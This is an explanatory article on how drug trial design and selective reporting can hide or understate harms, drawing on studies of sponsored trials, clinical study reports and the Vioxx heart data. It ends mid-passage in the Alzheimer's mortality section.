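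Only the 20% figure comes directly from trials with known results. The larger figures hold only if the missing trials resemble the 77 that reviewers found. If they do, doctors are also missing a lot of information about side effects, because an unpublished trial's data on harms usually don't appear in journals.

Oostrom also tested whether companies had designed their trials differently. Within each pair, sponsored and unsponsored trials were similar in dose, length, size and most patient characteristics. These features explained about 4% of the effect, but the interval ran from −38% to 45%, so design could still explain nearly half. The data also lacked some features that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients and what other illnesses the patients had.

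In July 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register new trials before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide a trial that goes badly. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. It was close to zero in registered trials, but those made up only 12% of the sample. Other rules were also changing, including a 2007 US law on reporting results, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Studies of registration itself are a more direct test of its effect.

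### Trials that need only a near tie

*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) examined 319 trials from across medicine that compared two or more active treatments in at least 100 people. The trials came from a random half of those listed for 2011 in PubMed, an index of medical articles. Companies funded 182 of them, and those 182 enrolled 82% of all participants. Results favoured the newer treatment in about 82% of company-funded trials and 63% of the others. After adjustment for trial size and design, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with company funding (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

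Only three of the 319 trials had two sponsors that each owned one of the drugs being compared. In such a trial, each company would have a reason to object to a design that favoured the other's drug.

Part of the difference comes from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an established one by more than a set margin. Suppose the older drug helps 60% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. The new drug passes if the confidence interval rules out a shortfall of more than 10 points, so it can pass even if the best estimate is that it helps only 57%. Flacco and colleagues grouped non-inferiority trials with equivalence trials, which test whether two drugs differ by more than a margin in either direction. Of the 57 company-funded trials in this group, 55 (96%) had favourable results.

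Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, replied with an older set of 175 non-inferiority comparisons. The new treatment succeeded in 83% of them, with no important difference between funders. They concluded that the non-inferiority design is a very safe choice for anyone who wants a favourable result. But the design does not explain the whole funding gap in Flacco and colleagues' data. Among their trials that tried to show the new treatment was better, the published figures imply that about three-quarters of company-funded trials succeeded, compared with about three-fifths of the others.

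Flacco and colleagues suggested that companies may succeed because they run more rigorous trials, choose drugs that are likely to win, choose favourable designs, or leave failures unpublished. They thought it impossible to say how much each of these contributes.

### Design choices that affect reported harms

Nearly all of this evidence concerns efficacy or overall conclusions. The closest measure of harm in Oostrom's data is the share of patients who dropped out, since side effects are one reason people leave a trial. Within each pair of drugs, the share was slightly lower for sponsored drugs, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

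A company can make its drug look safer without falsifying anything by giving the rival drug at too high a dose, which causes more side effects. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems with no extra benefit. According to Heres and colleagues, risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses and some allowed up to 12 mg.

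Too low a dose of the rival drug makes it less effective but probably easier to tolerate. The Drug Effectiveness Review Project's *Atypical Antipsychotic Drugs* (2019) lists a 26-week trial of aripiprazole at 30 mg a day against olanzapine at 10 to 15 mg. The guideline that Heres and colleagues used gave a range of 10 to 30 mg for both drugs, so aripiprazole was at the top of its range and olanzapine was near the bottom.

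The dose can also affect which drug appears more effective. In September 2026 Novo Nordisk announced that people with diabetes had lost 12.4% of their weight on a low dose of its experimental drug CagriSema and 9.1% on a low dose of Eli Lilly's tirzepatide. In another comparison, which Novo had published in February, people lost 25.5% on tirzepatide and 23% on CagriSema, according to *Novos vægttabshåb slår konkurrents i nyt studie* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T. The trials also differed in length, so dose may not be the only reason for the reversal. The February result is an example of a company publishing a trial in which its own drug did worse.

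The choice of rival drug also matters. Heres and colleagues questioned the value of testing a drug already known to cause little weight gain against one known to cause a lot. The sponsor's drug is almost sure to look better, and doctors learn little. When both drugs cause the same side effect, the comparison may show no difference even if both are harmful. Merck's choice of naproxen as the comparator for rofecoxib (Vioxx) led to a dispute over which drug explained a difference in heart attacks.

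Testing a drug in people unlikely to suffer side effects lowers the number of side effects in every group. Novartis's PARADIGM-HF trial of the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, published in 2014, began with a run-in period in which patients took the older drug and then the new one. About a fifth of the roughly 10,500 people who started dropped out before random assignment, many of them because of side effects. This was reasonably fair to both drugs, since patients had to tolerate each. But side effects were probably less common in the main trial than doctors should expect among new patients.

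Short trials miss harms that take time to develop. The trials in Oostrom's sample lasted nine weeks on average, although many people take these drugs for years. *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?* (2006) reports that patients on olanzapine gained an average of 1.3 pounds a month in CATIE, a publicly funded comparison of antipsychotics. At that rate, a patient would gain less than 3 pounds in nine weeks but about 23 pounds in 18 months. Oostrom found that sponsored trials were no shorter than others of the same drugs, so short follow-up is common whoever funds the trial.

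A lenient margin that applies only to benefits does not change the number of side effects. Heres and colleagues criticised two ziprasidone trials in which the drug would have counted as equivalent even with only about 60% of its rival's effect. But if the margin applies to a harm, a drug can pass while still causing some of that harm. From 2008 the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out large increases in heart risk. The upper end of the confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval and eventually below 1.3. A drug that raised the risk by 10% could meet both limits in a large enough trial.

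Trials often combine several kinds of event into a composite outcome, which can hide an increase in one of them. SAVOR-TIMI 53, a company-funded trial of the diabetes drug saxagliptin, used a composite of cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke, hospital admission for heart failure or unstable angina, and procedures to reopen heart arteries. Scirica and colleagues reported in 2013 that 12.8% of patients on saxagliptin and 12.4% on placebo had at least one of these events, a hazard ratio of 1.02. But admissions for heart failure, counted separately, were 27% more frequent on the drug (interval 7% to 51%). The article reported both figures, so readers could see the increase, which the composite alone would not have shown.

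How staff ask about side effects can matter even more. Montejo-González and colleagues (1997) studied 344 Spanish patients on antidepressants. Only 14% reported sexual problems unprompted, but 58% did when doctors asked directly. Failing to ask leaves fewer recorded cases for every drug, which makes a real difference between drugs harder to detect. Splitting a side effect across several terms during coding causes the same problem.

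### One invented drug in four trials

Suppose a new pill for gout has no effect on the heart for six months and then triples the risk of a heart attack. A quarter of gout patients are at high risk, with a 4% chance of a heart attack each year without the pill. The rest have a 0.4% chance. The company could run any of the four trials below, each with 2,000 people on the pill and 2,000 on placebo. Assume each trial has exactly the number of heart attacks these risks predict, so that luck doesn't affect the results.

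| Who takes part, and for how long | Heart attacks on pill | Heart attacks on placebo | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, 12 months | 52 | 26 | 2.0 | 1.25 to 3.2 |
| Low-risk patients only, 12 months | 16 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.86 to 4.7 |
| All patients, 6 months | 13 | 13 | 1.0 | 0.46 to 2.2 |
| Low-risk patients only, 6 months | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.25 to 4.0 |

The first trial shows the danger. Excluding high-risk patients leaves the ratio at 2, but with too few heart attacks for the difference to be statistically significant. Halving the follow-up removes the difference. After the last trial, the company could truthfully report four heart attacks in each group, and an outsider who checked every record would find no error. The only warning in the results is the wide confidence interval, and a doctor could not learn from it that the risk rises after six months.

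### Reasons for these choices

Many of these choices have good scientific or ethical reasons. Doctors may be unwilling to give a fragile patient a drug whose dangers they do not yet know. If an effective treatment already exists, giving some patients a placebo can be unethical, and a non-inferiority trial avoids this. A new drug that is about as good as the old one can be worth having if it is safer or cheaper. Composite outcomes let researchers answer a question with fewer patients, and a run-in period can reduce the number who later stop treatment.

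Some choices that look unfair in hindsight were reasonable at the time. Heres and colleagues acknowledge that the earliest trials against risperidone probably began before the evidence for lower doses was available. In many trials, researchers took the dose ranges from the rival manufacturer's instructions.

Regulators accept many of these designs and sometimes ask for them. The FDA set the margins for diabetes drugs, and according to Oostrom it recommends testing new antidepressants against both a placebo and a standard treatment. But regulators mainly decide whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. A trial can be good enough for that and still be a poor guide to which of two drugs is safer, or to what will happen to sicker patients over several years.

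Independent trials can have the same problems, and they are often smaller. Heres and colleagues found nine trials without company funding, which had between 9 and 113 patients per group, too few to detect most uncommon side effects. They doubted that public money would ever pay for all the trials that schizophrenia treatment needs, so they looked for ways to improve company trials. They suggested, for example, that a sponsor ask its competitor to propose the doses for the competitor's drug.

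## Published papers compared with the full trial records

Comparisons of trials by funder mostly rely on what trial authors chose to publish. Other researchers have checked journal articles against fuller records of the same trials, counting the adverse events that appear only in the fuller records. Each article and its fuller record describe the same patients taking the same drug, so a better drug or an easier comparator cannot explain a difference between them.

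### How the comparison works

The fuller record may be the company's clinical study report, a regulator's file or an entry in a public registry such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. The clinical study report is usually the most detailed. It often exceeds a thousand pages and can list every adverse event in every patient. If the report lists 500 adverse events and the published paper lists 180, the paper omits 64% of them.

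Before comparing a published article with a full trial report, researchers have to be sure that both describe the same trial, because a wrong match could suggest differences in reporting that don't exist. Older articles often omit the trial's identification number, which makes this difficult. Maund, Tendal and colleagues (2014), in *Benefits and harms in clinical trials of duloxetine*, matched articles to reports by study number, condition treated, number of patients, trial length and dose.

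Some researchers instead compare a set of published trials with a separate set of unpublished ones. This gives weaker evidence because the two sets may differ in patients, doses or quality. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, found 14 studies that made such comparisons, and only one had adjusted for these differences.

### How much the articles leave out

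Golder and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared published and unpublished information on harms, most of them about drugs. In the matched comparisons, a median of 46% of published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished versions. Some of the studies counted an article as lacking this information if it gave only selected events or left out the numbers, so an article counted this way may still have mentioned harms.

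Eleven of the studies counted the events themselves, and all 11 found more in the unpublished versions. A reader with only the articles would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events (median 64%), and between 2% and 100% of the serious adverse events. The reviewers also found 24 comparisons of particular kinds of event, such as deaths or breathing problems. The unpublished documents had more events in 18 of these, the numbers were equal in three, and the articles had more in three, all from the same study.

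These figures may overstate the usual gap. Most of the studies covered a single drug or class of drugs, often one that had already caused concern. Golder and colleagues also warned that researchers who find a large discrepancy may be more likely to publish it.

Omissions were less extreme in a broader sample. The Publication Plan's *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015) summarises a study of 300 trials whose registry entries listed serious adverse events. No journal article existed for 78 of them. Among the 202 with a matching article, 26 articles did not mention serious events, four reported that none had occurred, and 33 did not give the total for each treatment group. Readers of about three in ten of these articles therefore could not compare the true numbers of serious events on the drug and on the alternative.

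Newer trials have similar problems. CenterWatch's *Clinical Trial Registries Don't Include All Side Effects, Study Shows* describes a comparison of published articles with clinical study reports for 42 trials of 13 cancer drugs whose makers applied for European approval between 2015 and 2018. In 40% of the trials, the two documents gave different numbers of deaths caused by adverse events. Only half of the articles reported how many patients had at least one serious adverse event.

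### Missing deaths and suicide attempts

Published articles on drug trials have left out deaths, which are harder to justify omitting for lack of space than mild headaches. *Duty to Warn*, a paper on suicide warnings for antidepressants, cites a 2014 study by Hughes and colleagues that compared articles on 142 trials of six psychiatric drugs with the summaries the companies had posted online. The articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths in the summaries (62%) and 8 of the 15 suicides (53%).

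The summaries listed 1,608 serious adverse events among patients taking the drugs, and the articles listed 914. The gap varied greatly between drugs. Articles on atomoxetine, a drug for attention deficit disorder, listed about 15% as many serious events as the summaries did, while articles on the antipsychotic aripiprazole listed slightly more than the summaries.

In 70 of the 142 trials, the article and the summary gave different numbers of serious events. In 18 of these, the article covered only part of the trial, typically the first few weeks. In another 18, it used a narrower definition, such as events that the doctor blamed on the drug. In 24, the article simply left out some events, and in ten it was more complete or more precise than the summary. Hughes and colleagues looked only at the first full article on each trial, so some of the missing events may have appeared in later ones.

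Maund and colleagues obtained the clinical study reports for nine trials of the antidepressant duloxetine from the European regulator. The reports averaged 1,525 pages, while the published articles on the same trials averaged 10. The typical article left out about 400 adverse events that had begun or worsened during treatment. The summaries that Eli Lilly, the drug's maker, had posted on its website typically left out 166.

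The articles reported the most serious events better. Five people died in the nine trials, and the articles accurately reported the four deaths that occurred in trials published in journals. But three articles did not mention whether any serious adverse events had occurred. In the largest trial, three of the 533 patients attempted suicide and a fourth may have, all during an opening phase in which everyone took duloxetine. Two of the three articles on that trial reported the three definite attempts. Lilly's online summary reported none, because it listed only events that affected at least 2% of patients, and even four patients would be 0.75%.

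Sharma, Guski and colleagues (2016), in *Suicidality and aggression during antidepressant treatment*, examined 64,381 pages of reports on 70 trials of five antidepressants. They also checked Lilly's online summaries for duloxetine and fluoxetine. The summaries included all eight deaths that occurred after patients were randomly assigned, but only two of 20 suicide attempts and none of 14 cases of suicidal thoughts.

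The study reports themselves were sometimes misleading. Of 62 suicide attempts during the randomised phase, the companies had coded 27 as "emotional lability" or worsening depression, although the case descriptions clearly showed suicide attempts. One report's tables listed a deliberate paracetamol overdose as "elevated liver enzymes".

Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the companies had misreported four deaths, each time in the drug's favour. One patient on venlafaxine attempted suicide on day 21 of a 56-day treatment and died five days later. The company classed the death as happening after the study because the patient had stopped treatment following the attempt. But when a patient on placebo died 26 days after the randomised phase ended, the company counted the death because the patient had taken the pills until the day before. Either rule might be defensible, but using both favours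 the drug. The fourth death is more debatable, since the patient died three months after treatment ended. After random assignment there were only nine deaths on the antidepressants and four on placebo, so reclassifying one or two could change the comparison.

### The filters between the record and the article

Many of the adverse events missing from published papers were left out because of rules about which events to report. *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* (2019) examined 28 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain and quetiapine for depression in bipolar disorder. None of the articles or other public sources included every adverse event from its trial. Every rule the sources stated set a minimum frequency, ranging from 1% to 10% of patients. Some also required the event to be more common on the drug than on placebo, or at least twice as common.

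Researchers combined criteria such as how common an event was and how it compared with placebo into 45 possible rules for selecting which adverse events to report, then applied them to the full reports of eight trials. One quetiapine trial had recorded 316 different kinds of adverse event. Reporting only those that affected at least 1% of patients in any group would have left 126, and a 2% threshold would have left 67. Reporting only those that affected at least 10% of patients on quetiapine and were twice as common as on placebo would have left five. Every public source on that trial that stated its rule had used this last one.

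The researchers found no evidence that anyone had chosen these rules before seeing the results. An author could therefore have tried several and kept the one that gave the most reassuring table. The documents don't show whether anyone did this.

Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche (2016), in *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers*, found different filters in articles on a single drug. Roche had run seven placebo-controlled trials of its slimming pill orlistat, which blocks the absorption of fat. Four of the articles gave enough detail to compare the numbers of events. The figures for trials 3 and 4 are for the 120 mg dose:

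| Trial | Events the article reported | Orlistat, report | Orlistat, article | Placebo, report | Placebo, article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 3% of patients, not judged "unrelated" to the drug | 661 | 220 | 534 | 112 |
| 2 | More than 5% of patients, not judged "unrelated" | 1,511 | 483 | 1,086 | 162 |
| 3 | "Common" events | 1,280 | 208 | 1,087 | 38 |
| 4 | Digestive events judged possibly or probably related and twice as frequent as on placebo | 1,737 | 240 | 1,327 | 35 |

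Six of the seven articles stated that the researchers had recorded all adverse events. This may have been true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the article reported them all.

Reporting only "drug-related" events relies on the treating doctor's opinion of the cause. Doctors tend to recognise side effects they already expect, such as oily stools on orlistat, but are more likely to judge an unexpected one unrelated to the drug. The report then leaves out the cases that might have revealed it.

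Reporting only the side effects that show a large or statistically significant difference between groups also leaves out many real harms, since few trials are big enough to show such a difference for an uncommon side effect. A reviewer who later pools several trials then lacks the patient counts needed to combine them. The article on the largest duloxetine trial, for example, stated only that the overall rates of adverse events did not differ significantly, without giving the number of patients affected.

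### How a 5% threshold can hide a common side effect

In a hypothetical trial, 400 people take a new pill for back pain and 400 take a placebo. The pill makes some people agitated. Doctors describe the agitation in different words, and the coder records each term as a separate event. Each affected person has only one of the four labels below. The article will list any event that affected at least 5% of either group.

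| Label | On the pill | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 16 (4%) | 7 (1.75%) |
| Restlessness | 14 (3.5%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Nervousness | 10 (2.5%) | 4 (1%) |
| Irritability | 8 (2%) | 3 (0.75%) |
| All four together | 48 (12%) | 20 (5%) |

The article mentions none of the labels for agitation because each one falls below 5%. In total, 12% of the people on the pill became agitated, compared with 5% on placebo, a risk ratio of 2.4 (confidence interval about 1.5 to 4.0). The same article would list headaches that affected 6% of each group.

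Sharma and colleagues looked in antidepressant trial reports for akathisia, a severe restlessness that may increase the risk of suicide. They found no cases in the paroxetine reports and suspected that the company had coded it under other terms. In three sertraline trials, where they could see the doctors' original words, the company had coded akathisia as "hyperkinesia". In the orlistat trials, doctors often wrote "diarrhoea", and Roche always changed it to "liquid stools". According to some of the protocols, this was because diarrhoea had no agreed definition. But Roche also had separate terms for soft stools, oily stools and more frequent bowel movements, so related complaints were listed separately.

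Grouping related labels would reveal the agitation again, but too broad a group can hide it. Suppose the authors combine the four labels with low mood and poor sleep, which affect another 100 people in each group. The totals become 148 and 120, and the ratio falls from 2.4 to about 1.2. Few authors grouped events at all in the gabapentin and quetiapine trials. Mayo-Wilson reported in *Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately Part 2* that authors grouped events by body system in two of the 18 trials with only public sources.

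### Counting people, events or days

Schroll and colleagues also counted the adverse events in one orlistat trial, of people with type 2 diabetes, using the list of individual events in an appendix to the trial report. They found 3,446, while the report's summary gave 2,128. Roche had counted repeated episodes of the same problem in the same person only once, without explaining this in the report.

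The difference between orlistat and placebo in this trial depends heavily on how adverse events are counted. The share of patients with at least one adverse event was almost the same, 96% on orlistat and 94% on placebo. Counting every episode gives an average of 12.8 per affected person on orlistat and 9.6 on placebo, a ratio of 1.3. The episodes also lasted longer on orlistat, and their combined length was 288 days per person against 141 on placebo, a ratio of 2.0. These totals probably count a day twice if someone had two problems at once.

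Counting people rather than episodes prevents one patient with 40 episodes of diarrhoea from dominating the total. It also suits the usual statistical tests, which assume that each observation comes from a different person. But people who take a drug every day would also want to know how long the side effects last. Roche had recorded the length of each event but did not summarise it in either the report or the article.

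In the same trial, 23 patients on placebo and 12 on orlistat left because of "adverse events", which made the drug look easier to tolerate. But 14 of the 23 left because of high blood sugar, which orlistat was supposed to lower. Classing high blood sugar as an adverse event in effect counted the drug's benefit a second time, as a safety advantage.

### Whether the missing events change the risk

An article can leave out most adverse events and still give the right risk ratio. If 100 people on a drug and 50 on placebo have nausea, and the article leaves out half the cases in each group, the ratio is still 2. The estimate becomes less precise, but it is biased only if the article leaves out a larger share of cases in one group than in the other.

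Golder and colleagues found 20 pooled analyses that reviewers had run both with and without unpublished data. Adding the data narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of them but seldom changed the direction of the result. In three analyses an increase in risk became statistically significant, and in one a significant increase became non-significant. They cautioned against concluding that unpublished data make little difference, since these were only 20 of thousands of such analyses and most concerned rare events. The result is still evidence against the idea that risks are generally much higher than articles report.

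The orlistat articles may have made the drug look worse in one respect. In trial 4, the full report listed 1,737 adverse events on orlistat and 1,327 on placebo, a ratio of 1.3. The article listed 240 and 35, a ratio of nearly 7, because it included only digestive problems that orlistat was known to cause. A doctor reading the article would have learned about oily stools but nothing about adverse events elsewhere in the body.

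Using the fuller antidepressant trial records, Sharma and colleagues estimated that the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour among children and adolescents were 2.4 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (interval 1.3 to 4.3). For adults the odds ratio was 0.81 (0.51 to 1.28), which showed no clear increase. The researchers had lists of individual patients' adverse events for only 32 of the 70 trials, and no case report forms, so they thought that many events were still missing from the reports.

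Journal articles also sometimes report more adverse events than the trial registry does. In *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Paladin and Pranić (2022) compared the registry entries for 45 hay fever trials with the published articles. For serious adverse events, seven articles gave a lower number than the registry and one gave a higher number. For other adverse events, 24 articles gave a higher number and 12 gave a lower one. The registry requires non-serious events to be listed only if they affect more than 5% of a group, and many of the articles used a lower threshold or none.

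### The same check on benefits

Researchers have used the same method to check whether articles exaggerate how well drugs work. This is simpler, because each trial usually has a single primary outcome. To get a drug approved in the US, a company must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those that failed.

In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared FDA files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the results of 23 of these trials had never been published. The estimated benefit of each drug was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA data than in the journals. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) notes that only about half of the trials had found a significant benefit, while nearly all the published reports claimed one.

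Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 trials that the FDA considered positive were published with conclusions that agreed with the FDA's. Of the 15 trials it considered negative, 7 (47%) were published with such conclusions, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The newer drugs' average benefit was 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA data and 0.29 in the journals, an exaggeration of about a fifth. For the older drugs, the difference was twice as large, at 0.10.

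The improvement was uneven. All four negative trials of vortioxetine were published in line with the FDA's conclusion, but none of the five negative trials of vilazodone was published. The study covered only benefits, so it doesn't show whether the reporting of harms improved.

### What this shows about companies

Lack of space explains some of the omissions. No journal could print all 316 kinds of adverse event from the quetiapine trial, and most of them probably had nothing to do with the drug. But lack of space is a poor reason for leaving out deaths or serious adverse events. As Paladin and Pranić point out, stating that there were none takes only a few words. Journals can also now put long tables online, which they could not do when the orlistat articles appeared.

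Some of the researchers had strong views about the industry. Gøtzsche, who helped write the studies of orlistat, duloxetine and suicidality, also wrote a book called *Deadly Medicines and Organised Crime*. But a review with company backing reached the same conclusion about the documents. Moore, Derry and colleagues (2005), in *Tolerability and adverse events in clinical trials of celecoxib*, used company reports on 31 trials of Pfizer's painkiller. Pfizer supplied the reports, helped pay for the work and employed one of the reviewers. Moore and colleagues found that company reports contained much more information than published papers and were an ideal source on harms. However, they generally could not work out how long patients had taken the drug from the 180,000 pages they had for 23 of the trials.

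It is harder to tell whether the omissions were deliberate. Maund and colleagues found that the duloxetine reports contradicted themselves on 15 events, but the contradictions did not consistently favour the drug, which suggests ordinary mistakes. The errors in reporting four deaths in the antidepressant trials all favoured the drug, which is suspicious but far from proof that they were deliberate. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way, for or against the drug, about one time in eight.

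These studies also do not show that companies leave out more than universities do. Researchers can check company articles against detailed records, but they usually have nothing similar for university trials. A university team seldom writes a clinical study report, because it is not applying to sell a drug. All eight full reports in the gabapentin and quetiapine study came from manufacturers.

The share of missing events could be misleading even with such records. Suppose a company records 500 adverse events and publishes 200, while a university team running a similar trial records 150 and publishes 100. The company has left out 60% and the university 33%, but the company's article reports twice as many events. This fits the survey of 370 trials described by Golder and Loke, in which company-funded articles reported adverse events more completely than others. A fair test would need trials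 in which both kinds of researcher collected side effects the same way and kept records that outsiders could examine.

Full trial records are still hard to get. Mayo-Wilson, Qureshi and colleagues (2023) reanalysed individual patients' data to report previously undisclosed harms two decades after the trials, in *Harms were detected but not reported in six clinical trials of gabapentin*. Siddiqui (2025) requested clinical study reports from 36 authorities for a new review of duloxetine.

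## The Vioxx heart data

Outsiders can rarely compare a company's internal analysis of a trial with what it told the regulator and what it published. Lawsuits made this possible for rofecoxib, a Merck painkiller sold as Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of patients sued, and Merck had to hand over internal documents, which Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* puts at 20 million pages.

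Rofecoxib went on sale in 1999. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation. Blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, but it also makes blood less likely to clot. Rofecoxib mainly blocked COX-2, so Merck expected it to be gentler on the stomach. But it would not reduce clotting as the older drugs did, and there were biological reasons to think it might make clots more likely.

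### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Doctors at 301 centres had randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to one drug or the other and followed them for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib dose was 50 mg a day, twice the maximum recommended for long-term use. Patients who needed aspirin could not take part.

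The trial had an independent data and safety monitoring board, and only two of the 14 members of its steering committee worked for Merck. The result on its main question was also in rofecoxib's favor. Serious stomach problems occurred at a rate of 2.1 per hundred person-years on rofecoxib, compared with 4.5 on naproxen.

In the rofecoxib group, 0.4% of patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% in the naproxen group. For stomach problems, Bombardier and colleagues had divided the risk on rofecoxib by the risk on naproxen. For heart attacks they did the reverse, which gave a risk ratio of 0.2, and they described the result as a reduction with naproxen. The usual calculation shows that heart attacks were more than four times as common on rofecoxib. The article gave only percentages, so readers could not see how many people had heart attacks.

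VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Naproxen interferes with clotting, as aspirin does, so the second explanation was plausible. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent more than three-quarters of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents about a third of non-fatal heart attacks in people at high risk.

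Jüni and colleagues (2004) later pooled 11 observational studies in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* and estimated that naproxen prevents about 14% of heart attacks (ratio 0.86, interval 0.75 to 0.99). With an effect of that size, a risk five times as high as on naproxen would still be 4.3 times as high as on no drug. Doctors had much less evidence about naproxen in 2000, so it was then a reasonable hypothesis that its protective effect explained the difference. Bombardier and colleagues nevertheless worded their main result as if that hypothesis were correct.

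### Three missing heart attacks

The VIGOR article counted heart attacks only up to 10 February 2000 but counted stomach problems for longer. Three more people on rofecoxib, and nobody on naproxen, had heart attacks between the two cut-offs, and the article left these three out.

In December 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, questioned the integrity of the article's heart data. They had known about the three heart attacks since 2001 but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them. Lawyers had since obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000. It showed that at least two authors knew of the heart attacks two weeks before they submitted their first revision, and four and a half months before publication. The editors published these figures:

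| Patients and period | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, to the earlier cut-off | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All patients, with the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| Patients who did not need aspirin, to the earlier cut-off | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| Patients who did not need aspirin, with the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

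The heart attack rate on rofecoxib hardly changed with the extra weeks of data, going from 0.73 per 100 person-years (17 heart attacks in 2,315 person-years) to 0.74 (20 in 2,698). The ratio of the rofecoxib rate to the naproxen rate rose because the naproxen group had several more weeks without a heart attack, which lowered its rate from 0.17 to 0.15.

The omission mattered more for patients who did not need aspirin. About 4% of the people in VIGOR should have been taking aspirin because of past heart disease or stroke, and they had 8 of the 21 heart attacks in the original count. Bombardier and colleagues reported no significant difference between the drugs among everyone else, so a doctor could conclude that rofecoxib was safe for the heart in ordinary patients. But all three missing heart attacks were in patients who did not need aspirin, and adding them raised the relative risk in that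 group from 2.25 to 3.00, though the confidence interval still just included 1. Even the original figures were not reassuring, since they were compatible with a tenfold increase.

Curfman and colleagues also reported that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted. They found this by examining a computer disk.

### How Merck and the outside authors replied

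Merck said that the three heart attacks occurred after a "pre-specified" cut-off date and did not materially change the article's conclusions. According to MM+M's *NEJM: Merck study omitted bad data*, the company also said that it had given the data to the FDA in 2000 and presented them at a public meeting of the agency's advisers in 2001. Merck (2006) stood by the article in a February press release. Fox News reported that the authors from outside the company also stood by it and told the journal that it needed no correction.

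One of them, the rheumatologist Thomas Schnitzer, gave a fuller defence in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that the monitoring board had decided during the trial to look at heart problems and had set the cut-off itself, and that researchers should not change such rules afterwards. He called a fourfold risk and a fivefold risk "essentially the same". On the deleted data, he said that the authors had removed an empty table.

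Schnitzer is right that the difference between 4.25 and 5.00 means little with so few heart attacks. Setting a cut-off in advance also stops researchers from picking whichever date suits them. But according to the article, the trial's design had not included a separate analysis of heart problems, so "pre-specified" can only mean that someone set the date while the trial was running. Schnitzer put the gap between the two cut-offs at about two weeks, but the editors' tables suggest about five weeks. They show an extra 383 person-years in the rofecoxib group, or about 35 days for each of its 4,047 patients.

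Authors can still mention events that occur after a cut-off. The article could have kept 17 heart attacks against 4 as its main result and added a sentence about the other three. The journal's editors told Pharmaceutical Executive that authors must report all relevant data on risk, including unexpected adverse events. According to Schnitzer, the outside authors did not know about the three heart attacks until six months after publication. The academics whose names gave the article much of its authority therefore knew less than their Merck co-authors.

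However, Merck had not hidden the heart attacks from the FDA. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported that the agency put them on its website in February 2001, less than three months after the article appeared. The *New England Journal* then waited almost five years to express concern. Berman (2021) argues that a careful editor should have noticed the article's defects and that the FDA's advisers also failed to act on the heart risk. Berman adds that Vioxx would otherwise not have been approved, but the drug was already on sale when Merck ran VIGOR.

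### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. These trials compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference, and the dose was the ordinary 25 mg. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses court documents to compare Merck's internal count of deaths with the counts it gave the FDA and those it published.

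Trial 091 followed 692 people with Alzheimer's disease for a year, and Trial 078 followed 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment for up to four years. In a memo of 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician compared the deaths so far using an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes deaths after people stop taking the pills. The trials' own plan for safety data called for this method. There had been 34 deaths on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.99 (confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77).

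Three months later Merck sent the FDA a safety report with 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. The report concluded that the deaths did not point to "a specific increased risk with rofecoxib". It had counted deaths over a different period in each trial:

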